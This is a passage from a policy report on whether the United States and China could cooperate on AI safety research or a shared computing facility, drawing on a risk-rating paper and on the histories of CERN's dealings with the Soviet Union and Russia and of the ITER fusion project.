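In an April 2025 paper, Bucknall, Siddiqui and their co-authors made the most systematic attempt to decide what rivals could share. They first distinguish two kinds of cooperation. In coordination, the parties acknowledge shared views or agree on common goals, then pursue those goals separately. For example, in the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement, ministers from 27 countries and the EU affirmed shared intentions about AI without undertaking any joint work. In collaboration, the parties pursue a goal jointly, as the American and British safety institutes did when they tested models together.

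The agreements that the United States and China have both supported mostly involve coordination, rather than the collaboration that a joint computing facility would require. Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, and China co-sponsored an American-led resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly in 2024, as *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) recounts.

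Bucknall and colleagues then describe four risks of working with a rival. Joint research may advance AI capabilities everywhere, which a state would dislike if it wanted the benefits to itself. It may advance the rival's capabilities in particular, which mostly worries whoever is ahead. It may expose secrets, including some that have little to do with AI. For example, researchers need detailed knowledge of a country's networks to estimate how much damage an AI-enabled cyberattack could do to them. Finally, joint work may give a partner opportunities to do deliberate harm, such as hiding a backdoor in shared software or using shared chips to build a weapon.

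The paper rates four areas of research on these risks. *Verification* is methods for checking claims about AI systems. *Protocols* are agreed procedures and good practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident. *Infrastructure* is shared computers and research software. *Evaluations* are tests of what models can do and how safely they behave. The ratings are as follows.

| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Advances the rival's capabilities | Exposes secrets | Gives openings for harm |
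|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification is well suited to sharing between rivals because it mostly confirms or refutes claims already made. A method that measures how much compute a training run used, for example, does not improve the model. The parties can also agree in advance on what the method may reveal. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

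Some risk remains, because an inspector who has come to count chips may also see how the owner guards the building, and a partner who helps design a checking method could build in a flaw that later lets it cheat. To guard against such flaws, the authors suggest developing the software in public and paying people to find them.

Protocols are the best suited to sharing because they set down what the parties already know, and nobody needs access to a model to write one. Rivals could start from the safety frameworks that many Western developers have published and the safety commitments issued by a Chinese government think tank and signed by several leading Chinese developers. The main danger is political, because states and companies could use the protocols to favour their own industries, as they have often done with international standards.

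Infrastructure, which includes any joint computing facility, has the least favourable row in the table. The paper does not advise against cooperating on it, and treats some of it, such as software for running tests, as low-risk. Computers are harder to share safely because the same chips can be used for work other than safety research.

These ratings are structured judgements rather than measurements, and "moderate" has no numerical definition. The 22 authors all give affiliations in Europe or North America, and a Chinese panel might have worried more about, for example, depending on American chips. The authors state that they did not set out to investigate the benefits of cooperation in each area, so the table shows where cooperation is least dangerous, which may not be where it would do the most good.

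### What American and Chinese researchers already do together

Joint publications partly check these judgements, because they show what American and Chinese scientists have been willing and able to share. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, and still held that place in 2022, their last year of complete data. But most American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

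American and Chinese researchers wrote over 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to The National's *Chart of the week* (2025). These collaborations are a small share of the papers at NeurIPS, a major AI conference. Will Knight of WIRED found that American and Chinese laboratories collaborated on 141 of 5,290 papers there in 2025 (2.7 per cent), compared with 134 of 4,497 (3.0 per cent) the year before. In research on bias in AI, *Whose fairness?* (2026) counts only 13 American-Chinese papers, fewer than the United States wrote with Britain (29), Canada (17) or Germany (14).

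Research collaboration between China and the United States appears to be declining. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links a fall in international machine learning collaboration between 2020 and 2024 to less joint work between the two countries. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* reports the same separation across 74 critical technologies.

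China's safety research has grown quickly. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* reports 6,772 English-language articles with Chinese authors from 2019 to 2024, and 11,829 with American authors. Chinese output grew by 365 per cent over the period and American output by 66 per cent. The Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* finds that Chinese authors are still less prominent in safety research than in AI research overall. American researchers now have more potential partners in China, but there is little sign that they are working with a larger share of them.

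Co-authorship is good evidence that individuals can share methods and results, but weaker evidence that a joint facility would work, because co-authors can each use their own university's machine and publish everything. Co-authorship also risks advancing capabilities everywhere. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced the whole field. The United States and China both benefited, as did everyone else who read the paper, and a government that wanted a lead over its rival might not count that as a success.

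### A hard case: testing for biological-weapons ability

American and Chinese testers might want to find out together whether a new model would help a novice make a biological weapon. Both governments have reason to want the answer, since an outbreak could reach either country. Bucknall and colleagues use this kind of test as an example of sensitive evaluation.

The testers would first need a list of the steps at which novices usually fail, because help matters most there. They would write questions about those steps, along with the correct answers. They would then try to get the model to perform as well as it can, and perhaps run a trial in which some volunteers work with the model and others work without it. Finally, they would decide how much extra success counts as dangerous.

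The list of difficult steps is close to a guide for weapon-makers, and it could show a rival what the other country's defence laboratories know. The marked answers are even riskier to share. The elicitation techniques might improve the rival's models. A precise score would help anyone trying to build a model with this ability see whether they were making progress.

Thurnherr's scheme for safety institutes gives a rough idea of which work could be shared. By default, institutes would share testing standards, definitions of incidents and general testing software. They would decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods and, after a model's release, its test results. Only highly trusted partners would get access to unreleased models or see test results before release. She was writing about what Britain and the United States should share with a network that did not include China,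 so the limits between rivals would presumably be tighter. Thurnherr also co-wrote the Bucknall paper, so her scheme extends the same thinking and is not an independent check on it.

The case supports the low ranking of evaluations but casts some doubt on the perfect score for protocols. Bucknall and colleagues rate protocols as low-risk partly because the parties can avoid topics that involve national security, but those topics are central to biological testing. A protocol that only required careful testing with enough volunteers would be safe to share but nearly useless, and neither government would be likely to sign a useful one that named the laboratory steps to test.

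Some cooperation is possible between these extremes. The two sides could agree on the number of volunteers, the comparison group, how hard testers must try to elicit an ability, and how to report uncertainty. They could practise on harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty. Each would then test its own models with secret questions and tell the other whether a model had crossed the agreed threshold. However, neither could check the other's answer. Early trials of secure computing environments, which Bucknall and colleagues mention, suggest that testers can run a test without revealing the questions. But a state that could submit its model repeatedly would learn which changes raised the score, so the parties would also have to limit attempts.

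The 10,000-chip machine would hardly matter here, because querying a finished model takes little computing power. Biologists with the right clearances, volunteers, and permission to use the model are harder to get.

### Common method or common machine?

Much of the safety research that rivals could share requires only a common method. Two governments can agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on how to report a test result, without sharing computers. Researchers have kept up such exchanges even when political conditions were poor. According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, Washington had dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute by June 2025, and the international network of institutes had done the same by December. In March 2026, researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum still met Chinese scholars at Fudan University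 to compare their countries' rules for frontier AI. The meeting was probably easier because they were not negotiating for their governments.

Other work requires both sides to use the same model, but each can run it on its own computers, as the safety institutes did when they tested Llama. Much of the research into models' inner workings is of this kind. Neither side has to trust the other's equipment, because each can repeat the experiment on its own.

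A shared computer is worth its risks in fewer cases. One is a large training experiment whose result neither side would trust if the other had run it alone. The United States and China could each afford such an experiment, so they would share it to be confident in the result. Smaller states would join mainly for the computing power.

Verification research has a stronger case for a shared computer. If American engineers develop a method for measuring compute on American hardware, their Chinese colleagues have to trust that nobody has rigged the hardware. On a machine that both sides had bought, opened and inspected, each could try to cheat and see whether the other noticed. The Joint Verification Experiment served a comparable purpose for American and Soviet methods of measuring nuclear tests.

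Such a test bed combines the table's verification and infrastructure rows, so its risks depend on its size. At the speed assumed above, 500 chips would take more than three years to complete a GPT-4-sized run, so there would be little to gain from misuse. That many chips might be enough for the first trials of a measuring method. But a method that works on 500 chips could still fail on 100,000, and to find out, one member would have to let the other try it in a working data centre.

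## How does CERN work, and how did it deal with the Soviet Union and Russia?

CERN's accelerators drive protons or other particles to nearly the speed of light, and physicists study the resulting collisions. The European states that founded the laboratory were either allies of the United States or outside both Cold War blocs. The Soviet Union never joined, but it exchanged scientists with CERN and traded time on a Soviet accelerator for Western equipment. Russia also never joined, and CERN ended its cooperation with Russian institutes in 2024.

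### How Western Europe came to share a machine

Kowarski (1961), in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*, describes how physicists who wanted bigger machines and politicians who wanted visible signs of European unity came together after the war. A new accelerator in California had begun to produce discoveries in 1947, and around 1950 no European government seemed willing to pay to keep up on its own. In December 1949 the French physicist Louis de Broglie sent a message to a conference in Lausanne, proposing a common laboratory with more money than any one nation could provide.

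The atomic bomb had made governments willing to spend on nuclear research but also secretive about it. The physicists avoided this secrecy by choosing high-energy physics, which studies particles smaller than the atom and was separate from the secret work on uranium fission.

At a UNESCO conference in Florence in 1950, the American physicist Isidor Rabi publicly supported regional laboratories in Europe. Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva Neto write in *Competing for Collaboration on Particle Accelerators in the Multipolar Cold War World* that his motives were partly political, since he also endorsed an American report on using science to contain communism. In 1953 the French communist press accused CERN of putting European talent at the service of the United States. Opponents in Geneva forced a referendum on the site, and more than 70 per cent of voters supported CERN.

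UNESCO invited all its European members to a founding conference in December 1951, but the Eastern European countries did not reply. Eleven governments then signed a provisional agreement. The planners expected this first stage to cost $200,000 to $250,000, and every member could keep the resulting designs and estimates. Governments could therefore join easily before committing to the full seven-year cost, which the planners first estimated at 120 million Swiss francs and later at 130 million. When the permanent treaty came into force in September 1954, CERN already had 120 staff and had started digging. Kowarski, who had led one of the planning groups, thought this head start had no precedent in international science.

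Twelve states approved the treaty, according to Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's website for legal texts: Belgium, Denmark, France, West Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Yugoslavia. Eight of them belonged to NATO, and West Germany joined in 1955. German troops had occupied most of the other eleven a decade earlier, so CERN is reasonable evidence that former enemies can share a laboratory. But West Germany had no army in 1953 and was no longer their military rival.

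### The rules in the Convention

The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which CERN's members amended in 1971, sets CERN's rules. Under Article II, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Article III lets a member state withhold information if it thinks that sharing it would harm its security. Members can therefore keep their work at home secret even though CERN's results are public.

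The Council governs CERN, and each member has one vote. CERN had 25 members and 11 associate members in October 2026, according to *Sinkevičius ir ministrai su CERN vadovu aptarė Lietuvos siekį tapti pilnateise organizacijos* from the Lithuanian broadcaster tv3.lt. The table shows how many of the 25 members make up each majority the Convention requires.

| Decision | Majority required | Votes needed |
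|---|---|---|
| Admit a new member | All members | 25 |
| Approve a new programme, appoint a director-general, set the scale of contributions or expel a member | Two-thirds of all members | 17 |
| Adopt the budget | Two-thirds of members present and voting | 12, if 18 vote |
| Most other matters | Simple majority of members present and voting | 10, if 18 vote |

Members pay roughly in proportion to their net national income, averaged over three years, and the Council resets the scale every three years. The Council can also cap any one state's share of a programme. A state that joins later also pays towards what the others have already built. A member that owes more than two years' contributions normally loses its vote.

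At CERN, a large contributor has no more votes than a small one. Members probably accept this because several of the largest contributors pay similar amounts. The rule would be much harder to maintain in a joint computing facility where the United States supplied most of the chips.

CERN's staff may not take instructions from any government, and governments must not try to influence them. CERN has legal personality in its members' territories, so it can own property and sign contracts there. Its immunities, which protect it from national courts and officials, depend on separate agreements with each state. An AI facility that held models from the host state's rivals would need strong immunities, because the host state's police could otherwise enter and copy the models.

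CERN operates the accelerators, while groups of institutes from many countries build and run the experiments that use them. The institutes and their funders sign memoranda of understanding that set out who contributes what. In 2006, for example, Russia signed the memoranda for maintaining and operating the four large experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's biggest machine, according to CERN's *Russian Federation*. The Moscow Times (2024) reported that about 17,000 researchers take part in CERN's work, most of them from their home institutes. This division of work lets a state take part in experiments without joining CERN, which is how large numbers of Russian physicists came to work there.

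### A rival laboratory at Dubna

In 1955 a Soviet delegation informally proposed joining CERN. CERN declined, probably because it had decided to admit no new members for at least two years. That November, Boris Vannikov, a deputy minister in the department responsible for Soviet nuclear weapons, proposed a separate institute for the socialist countries. According to archival documents found by Hof and colleagues, he believed that the Americans had arranged CERN's creation and would exploit its results. He also warned that paying for CERN's facilities would not guarantee the communist countries access to them in the event of "possible complications". With its own institute, the bloc could negotiate an exchange with CERN and still have its own accelerator if the exchange broke down.

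Eleven states, including China, founded the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) at Dubna, north of Moscow, on 26 March 1956, according to JINR's *History*. The Soviet government contributed two formerly secret laboratories, whose equipment included an accelerator designed to accelerate particles to 10 billion electronvolts (10 GeV). Higher energies let physicists create heavier particles, and this machine was the most powerful of its time, so the institute had something to offer from the start.

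Contacts between CERN and Dubna began in July 1960, when three physicists from Dubna arrived at CERN for six months. CERN sent visitors to Dubna early in 1961. For many East European scientists, these exchanges remained the only way to take part in CERN's research until 1990, according to CERN's *JINR (Observer status suspended)*.

### What each side traded at Serpukhov

In October 1967 a new Soviet accelerator near Serpukhov, south of Moscow, reached 76 GeV, while CERN's largest machine reached 28 GeV. CERN's physicists wanted to use the Soviet machine, and the Soviet laboratory wanted Western instruments. The two sides had agreed on terms that July. Lock, who worked at CERN and took part in the exchanges, sets out the terms in *Collaboration CERN-JINR (Dubna) and CERN-USSR 1955-1975* (1975).

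CERN agreed to design, build, test and install a fast ejection system, which steers protons out of the accelerator's ring and on to a target, and a separator, which sorts particles called kaons from the others that the target produces. In return, CERN could run electronic experiments at the accelerator and obtain film from its bubble chambers, which are tanks of liquid in which passing particles leave trails of bubbles. Physicists could then study the photographs in Geneva. Joint teams did both kinds of work, and a committee of six scientists from each side supervised them.

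In the same period, France supplied a large bubble chamber called Mirabelle under its own agreement with Moscow.

Through the trade, about 50 Soviet scientists a year visited CERN from 1968 to 1975, and about 90 from CERN and its member states went to the Soviet Union. At one point about 100 people from CERN, including wives and children, lived beside the Soviet laboratory. CERN's equipment came into full use in 1972, and Lock adds that building it gave CERN experience for its own next accelerator.

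The collaboration also produced good physics. A joint team found that positive kaons became more likely to interact with protons as the kaons' energy rose. Theorists had to explain this result, and experiments at later machines confirmed it. CERN Courier's *Forty years of high-energy physics in Protvino* (2003) says it became known as the "Serpukhov effect". When the first results appeared, Physics Today's *CERN‐Serpukhov Collaboration Yields Data on Particle Yields* (1969) noted that this was the first time Western and Soviet scientists had each supplied part of the same instrument.

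In 1975 a new protocol opened CERN's accelerators to joint experiments with teams from Soviet institutes, but only one electronic experiment at a time. Individual scientists could still come to CERN under the older rules.

The United States made slower progress with Moscow than CERN did. Hof and colleagues attribute this partly to each government's insistence on exchanging equivalent specialists and resources. CERN could be more flexible. At Serpukhov it traded instruments for access to higher energies, and neither side had to show that the two were worth the same.

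These exchanges continued through serious political crises. Equipment for the first joint electronic experiment left CERN in July 1968, a month before Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and the experiment still went ahead. A decade later, CERN staff questioned whether to continue the programme after the Soviet authorities imprisoned the physicist and human rights activist Yuri Orlov, but it lasted until the end of the Soviet Union.

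### Why CERN needed almost no inspectors

The Convention provides for auditors to check the accounts, but not for inspectors to check what members do with the science. Inspectors would have had little to look for. CERN published its results, so members gained nothing by stealing them, and the results had little direct military use.

Openness can replace inspection only where states do not mind who gets the results. Publishing results also did nothing to control the equipment or the skills people acquired, and governments cared about both. Kowarski writes that the founders chose a field close enough to fission research for success at CERN to help national programmes.

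The United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom, mainly to stop Soviet engineers from copying Western products. For its shipments to Serpukhov, CERN had to list its equipment by country of origin and seek permission for the restricted items. Switzerland interpreted its own rules generously and the European governments agreed, but the US government blocked a laser and some similar equipment, so the staff at Serpukhov had to find replacements.

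*Investigating CERN's Science Diplomacy in the Midst of the Cold War* describes how the British manufacturer ICL's computers for Serpukhov caused serious friction between London and Washington, involving the CIA and CoCom. This is probably the most relevant episode in CERN's history for an AI facility, because the dispute was over computing power. The physicists' civilian purpose did not settle it, since a general-purpose computer could also do other work.

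Skills were harder to control. In 1970 CERN's director-general, Bernard Gregory, argued that Soviet physicists had to come to CERN to learn how to operate the equipment. The project could not have worked without this transfer of know-how, but the same kind of transfer makes it hard to put rival AI researchers in the same building. Hof and colleagues add that Cold War scientific exchanges were sometimes cover for spying on a partner's research and technology.

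The overlap with weapons work became clearer in the 1990s, when an international programme paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research. It funded 830 projects between 1992 and 1999 and gave grants to more than 30,000 people. CERN Courier describes CERN's part in the programme. Former weapons designers could evidently do useful work in or near particle physics, but this does not show that particle physicists trained at CERN went on to build weapons.

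Accelerators also have practical uses. At NICA, Dubna's new accelerator complex, scientists irradiate electronic components to test whether they would survive in space, as 360.ru's *Объединенный институт ядерных исследований отпраздновал 70-летие* (2026) reports. Both military and civilian satellites need such components.

This evidence suggests that CERN could do without inspectors partly because its members and the United States used export licences to check what crossed their borders. It is also consistent with the usual view that CERN's physics had little military value.

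### The break with Russia

CERN suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which is an associate member of CERN. Observer status had let Russia attend Council meetings without a vote. On 25 March the Council also suspended Dubna's observer status and gave up CERN's observer status at Dubna. According to Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024), the measures also barred scientists at each institution from the other's scientific councils and committees, and the two institutions cancelled their joint conferences.

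Ending the cooperation took much longer. The agreement with Russia ran for five years and renewed automatically unless one side gave at least six months' notice (CERN, 2023). CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022) shows that the Council's June 2022 decision on the matter required a two-thirds majority of all member states. In December 2023 the Council decided to let the agreements with Russia and Belarus expire. Cooperation with Belarus ended on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November, 33 months after the invasion. Moscow called the decision "politically motivated and absolutely unacceptable", according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (2024).

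In the meantime, Russian scientists who already had passes could keep working at CERN, but the experiments' papers no longer named their institutes. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine, CERN ceases* (2024) dates that decision to spring 2023. The break affected about 500 scientists, according to the headline of Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties*. CERN's spokesman estimated that about 90 had moved to other institutes and could continue, because the ban applied to institutions and not to Russian nationals.

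CERN treated Dubna differently. Russia hosts the institute and pays most of its costs, but CERN regards it as an international organisation. The Council decided not to terminate their 2010 cooperation agreement, which remained in force until January 2025. As of June 2026, Dubna was still taking part in CERN's work while the restrictions of March 2022 remained in place, according to CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*, a help page for visiting scientists. A Russian physicist who works for Dubna may therefore still be able to work on a CERN experiment, while a colleague at Serpukhov cannot.

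CERN kept cooperating with the Soviet Union after the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia but ended cooperation with Russia in 2024. The reason for the difference is not obvious, but the war in Ukraine was much larger, and Ukraine was an associate member of CERN. CERN also had less to lose in 2022, when it owned the world's most powerful accelerator, than in 1968, when the Soviet Union did.

### Membership for friends, exchange for rivals

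CERN's member states have pooled money and machines for decades, accepting equal votes despite unequal payments and letting an international staff run the laboratory. This is strong evidence that friendly states can cooperate this way, but not that the United States and China could, because CERN never had two military rivals among its members.

The Soviet exchanges are a better guide for rivals, and they are much more limited. Each side kept its own accelerator. The 1967 agreement specified the equipment CERN would supply, and a committee with equal numbers from both sides supervised the joint work. An AI version might link an American and a Chinese data centre through a short list of joint experiments, with neither government owning a share of the other's chips. The trade would be harder to arrange, however. At Serpukhov, each side had something the other wanted and could mostly have, whereas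 China would most want advanced chips from the United States, and American export controls exist to withhold them.

Because Russia was not a member, the Council could also end the relationship more easily, by letting an agreement expire. The Convention allows the Council to expel a member only for failing to meet its obligations under the Convention, and has no clause about a member that goes to war. If a joint computing facility had rivals as full members, they would need to agree in advance who keeps the chips, the data and the models if cooperation ends.

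This flexibility makes access uncertain for outsiders. Vannikov foresaw this in 1955, and in 2024 Russian institutes lost access to experiments they had helped to build. Russia still had its own laboratory at Dubna, with 15 member states and a new collider under way. A government that shared Vannikov's view would join an international AI facility only if it could also afford to run one at home.

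## How does ITER hold the United States, China, Russia and Europe in one project?

ITER is the only one of the three precedents in which the United States, China and Russia are building a machine together. No member has left since the treaty took effect in 2007, even after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Each member makes parts that the others could not replace without delay, and a member that leaves still owes its share of the construction cost. But research on the machine, originally planned to begin in 2020, is now due to begin in 2034.

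Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy, as in the sun. ITER is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber that uses magnets to hold an extremely hot gas, called plasma, away from its walls. Soviet scientists invented the design and started the first tokamak in 1958. ITER's target is 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, for 400 seconds at a time, but it will not generate electricity.

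### From a summit to a treaty

Soviet and Western fusion researchers had exchanged results since the late 1950s. Teams working on INTOR, an early joint reactor project, met in Vienna two to four times a year but never reached the design stage, according to the ITER Organization's *40 years ago in Geneva*. At the Geneva summit of November 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev called for "the widest practicable development of international cooperation" on fusion in the last item of their joint statement. The two leaders wanted a way out of Cold War tensions, and fusion scientists needed a much larger machine.

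Europe, Japan, Russia and the United States carried out the detailed design under a six-year agreement that expired on 21 July 1998. Europe, Japan and Russia signed a three-year extension without the United States. The US Energy Department had been ready to sign for months but gave way to pressure from Congress, according to Fusion Program Notes' *ITER Extension Agreement* (1998).

*Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000) traces how congressional support for ITER declined. In 1992 a House committee called the collaboration "a model of successful partnerships on large, scientific projects". By 1998 Congress doubted that the tokamak was the most promising technology and that the partners would meet their commitments. It also wanted to cut federal spending, and energy supply no longer seemed urgent. The United States could leave easily because the agreement had a fixed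 term and construction had not started.

In January 2003 President Bush announced that the United States would rejoin ITER. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2003) described a $5 billion project that could make commercial fusion available "as soon as 2050". China and South Korea joined the same year, and India in 2005.

The members then spent 18 months arguing over the site. Europe offered Cadarache in southern France, and Japan offered Rokkasho. The six members at the time split evenly, with China and Russia supporting Europe. In November 2004 the EU suggested that Europe, China and Russia could build ITER by themselves. The ITER Organization's *20 years ago, the ITER site decision* calls this "part threat, part actual prospect". The members agreed on Cadarache in June 2005, and Japan received a joint research programme with Europe as compensation. One result is JT-60SA in Japan, now the world's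 largest working tokamak. Neither the United States nor China had offered a site, so they were not competing to host ITER, as they might compete to host a shared data centre.

### What the Agreement requires

ITER's members signed the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) in Paris in November 2006. Its seven parties are China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom, the European nuclear energy community through which the EU takes part. Europe, as host, covers 45.6 per cent of the construction cost and the other six cover 9.1 per cent each, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

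The ITER Council must agree unanimously on the total budget, the cost shares, the choice of director-general and the admission of new members. On most other matters, members seek consensus and, if they fail, hold a vote weighted by contribution. Unlike CERN's large contributors, Europe therefore has more influence than any other member over routine decisions, but any member can block a new total budget.

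Each member supplies its in-kind share through a Domestic Agency, a national body that hires manufacturers and delivers the parts. A separate document estimates the value of the contributions. In 2005, Congress insisted that the United States must not pay for overruns on components made in other member countries. Under that rule, the member that makes a part bears the risk that it will cost more than planned.

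The annex on intellectual property separates what members invent for ITER from what their companies already knew. Members get a free licence to use each other's new inventions in their publicly funded fusion research, and they can license them for commercial fusion on terms as good as any other customer gets. Existing trade secrets have more protection. The ITER Organization may use them to build, run and repair the machine, but another member gets only a promise of "best efforts" to sell it a licence or the finished item. US ITER's *2025 ITER Project Update* (2025) advertises access to all ITER-developed technology for less than 10 per cent of the construction cost. That claim is fair, but the access does not include every manufacturer's methods.

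Article 20 of the ITER Agreement limits members to peaceful uses of anything they receive through the project and forbids them to pass it on for weapons. The Agreement provides no inspectors to enforce this and only commits members to consult each other. It also does not require members to hand over technology that their own export controls restrict.

These weak rules may have been enough because magnetic fusion has little military value. The United States declassified its magnetic fusion programme in 1957. Inertial confinement, another approach to fusion, has mainly supported American nuclear weapons work, and Congress moved it to the weapons research budget when the Energy Department was created. Rivals therefore shared magnetic fusion research and kept the more sensitive branch in their national programmes. AI research would be harder to divide this way because its chips have both civilian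 and military uses.

Since October 2017, when the Agreement had been in force for ten years, any member except the host has been able to give notice to withdraw. A member that withdrew would still owe its full contribution to construction and, if it left after operations began, its share of the dismantling costs. The licences it had granted would remain valid. The Agreement has no procedure for expelling a member.

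However, a member can fall behind on its contributions without leaving. In December 2007, two months after the Agreement took effect, Congress cut the $160 million planned for ITER that year to the equivalent of $37 million in 2023 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025). A Senate panel later voted to withdraw from the project. According to Physics Today's *Senate panel orders US withdrawal from ITER*, a staff member pointed out that withdrawing would mean negotiating with the six other parties and possibly paying penalties.

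### Why several members make the same part

Six of ITER's seven members worked on its magnets, though it would have been simpler to give each system to one member. *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development*, by ITER's director-general (Barabaschi, 2025), lists what each member made. Europe made ten of the large D-shaped coils and Japan made nine to the same design. Europe, Russia and China each produced ring-shaped coils, and the United States built the central magnet. Six members supplied wire made from a superconducting compound of niobium and tin. World production of this wire had been about 15 tonnes a year, and ITER needed several hundred tonnes.

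Every country insisted on making critical components, according to Michel Claessens, who has written a book on ITER. Antena 3's *Cum a ajuns Rusia să colaboreze la cel mai mare reactor termonuclear*, which relays reporting by The Economist, quotes him as calling the resulting division of work less than optimal. Governments wanted industries that could one day build fusion power plants, and American law required the United States to receive a share of ITER's high-technology manufacturing at least proportionate to its payment. The annex gives countries another reason to make components themselves, because if a licence does not include a competitor's workshop knowledge, they have to make the part to acquire that knowledge.

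The divertor, which removes heat and waste gas from the bottom of the chamber, shows how closely rivals can work together. Japan makes the outer targets, Europe the inner targets and the supporting bodies, and Russia the central domes. These parts all go to China, where a Chinese-led consortium will put together and test the 54 assemblies before shipping them to France. The Chinese engineers will handle Japanese and European parts that have to withstand intense heat and whose surfaces are accurate to a quarter of a millimetre over a metre and a half.

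### A vessel made in Korea and Europe

The vacuum vessel, the double-walled steel chamber that will contain the plasma, consists of nine sectors joined in a ring. South Korea made four and Europe five, so a Korean sector has to meet a European one in at least two places.

Three Italian-based partners, Ansaldo Nucleare, Westinghouse and Walter Tosto, built the five European sectors of ITER's vacuum vessel. They made each sector in four pieces at Monfalcone and Chieti, then welded the pieces together. The five sectors took more than two million hours of work and 750 kilometres of welds, according to 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*. The last reached Cadarache in autumn 2026. Genova 24's *Fusion For Energy, l'Europa consegna l'ultimo settore del Vacuum Vessel di Iter* (2026) reports that the work began 16 years earlier and that the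 Europeans drew on Korea's experience with the other sectors.

At the site, crews surround each sector with a thermal shield and two of the D-shaped coils, which Europe and Japan supplied. They lower this module, which weighs about 1,100 tonnes, into the reactor pit and position it to within millimetres. When all nine modules are in place, they will weld the sectors into a closed ring.

Sectors arrived with edges up to two centimetres out of place because the steel had shrunk and warped during welding. One module was already in the pit, so assembly stopped while crews lifted it out and took it apart. Welders added metal to the edges by hand, machines cut them back to shape, and inspectors tested the repairs with ultrasound.

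The thermal shields had a different fault. Inspectors examining them on arrival found leaks in a cooling pipe. Chlorine residues from manufacturing had cracked the metal, and the only remedy was to replace the pipes. Nuclear Engineering International gives the length of the pipes as about 23 kilometres, while 24tv.ua gives it as about 11.

Assembly of the core resumed in September 2024, and the three-year repair of the sector edges ended in 2026. Crews lowered the sixth module that July, almost six months ahead of the revised schedule, and the last module should follow in mid-2027.

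Most checks at ITER are practical ones like these. The director-general has to ensure that components are fit for use, the ITER Organization has a field team in every member's territory, and manufacturers test finished parts before shipping them. The warped module still reached the pit, so the checks either missed the fault or came too late. Other controls cover money and knowledge. Each member has a seat on the audit board, which examines the organisation's accounts. Every two years, an independent assessor with full access to the organisation's staff and records reviews its management. Members must also keep records of the licences they grant and make those records available to one another. No comparable body checks what a member does with the technology at home.

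### Cost and schedule

ITER was originally planned to finish construction in 2016 and start experiments in 2020. A new plan in 2016 set later dates, and by October 2020 the ITER Organization had admitted that it would miss the first of them. The ITER Organization's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) gives the latest revision. Deuterium and tritium, which appear in the table, are heavy forms of hydrogen that will be mixed to fuel ITER's full-power experiments.

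| Milestone | 2016 plan | 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025, a brief low-energy test | 2034, research with a more complete machine |
| Fusion with deuterium alone | About 2035 | 2035 |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Fusion with deuterium and tritium | 2035 | 2039 |

The delay is nine years for first operation and four for full-power fusion. The second figure is a fairer measure, because the 2025 test would have had little scientific value. As of 2025, the Council had signalled overall approval of the new schedule and approved spending to the end of 2028, subject to agreement in the members' capitals. In 2026 it confirmed that the project was following this plan.

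The cost is harder to establish. A Congressional Research Service report gives a 2006 estimate of $12 billion (about $18 billion in 2023 dollars), which had risen to about $27 billion by 2014. The 2024 plan adds $5.4 billion, for a total of roughly $32 billion. But the same report gives an initial figure of $10 billion and two increases of $5.2 billion each, which come to about $20 billion. The Polish fusion institute IFPiLM, in *ITER's New Project Baseline*, says a precise cost is hard to state because members contribute in kind and each pays its own manufacturers.

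In 2008 the Energy Department expected the American share of ITER to cost between $2.1 billion and $3.2 billion in 2023 dollars. The estimate is now $6.5 billion. If that pays for 9.1 per cent of the project, all of ITER would cost about $71 billion at American costs, more than twice the higher total above. A parliament that joined a computing facility on these terms would not know how much its agreed share would cost.

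### How much of the delay comes from sharing?

No official source gives the share of the delay due to each cause. The ITER Organization lists the pandemic, unprecedented components that were harder to make than expected, quality problems and over-optimistic planning. Slides by ITER's Becoulet also mention late deliveries, such as the vacuum vessel, and difficulties with the regulator. The Congressional Research Service names the division of work among many partners as a separate cause, alongside engineering complexity and poor management.

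ITER would have lost some of this time under any owner. It has nearly ten times the volume of the largest existing tokamaks, and steel shrinks when welded. The decision to line the chamber with tungsten instead of beryllium, at a cost of about $1 billion, was technical. Europe's five sectors took 16 years even though a single consortium built them.

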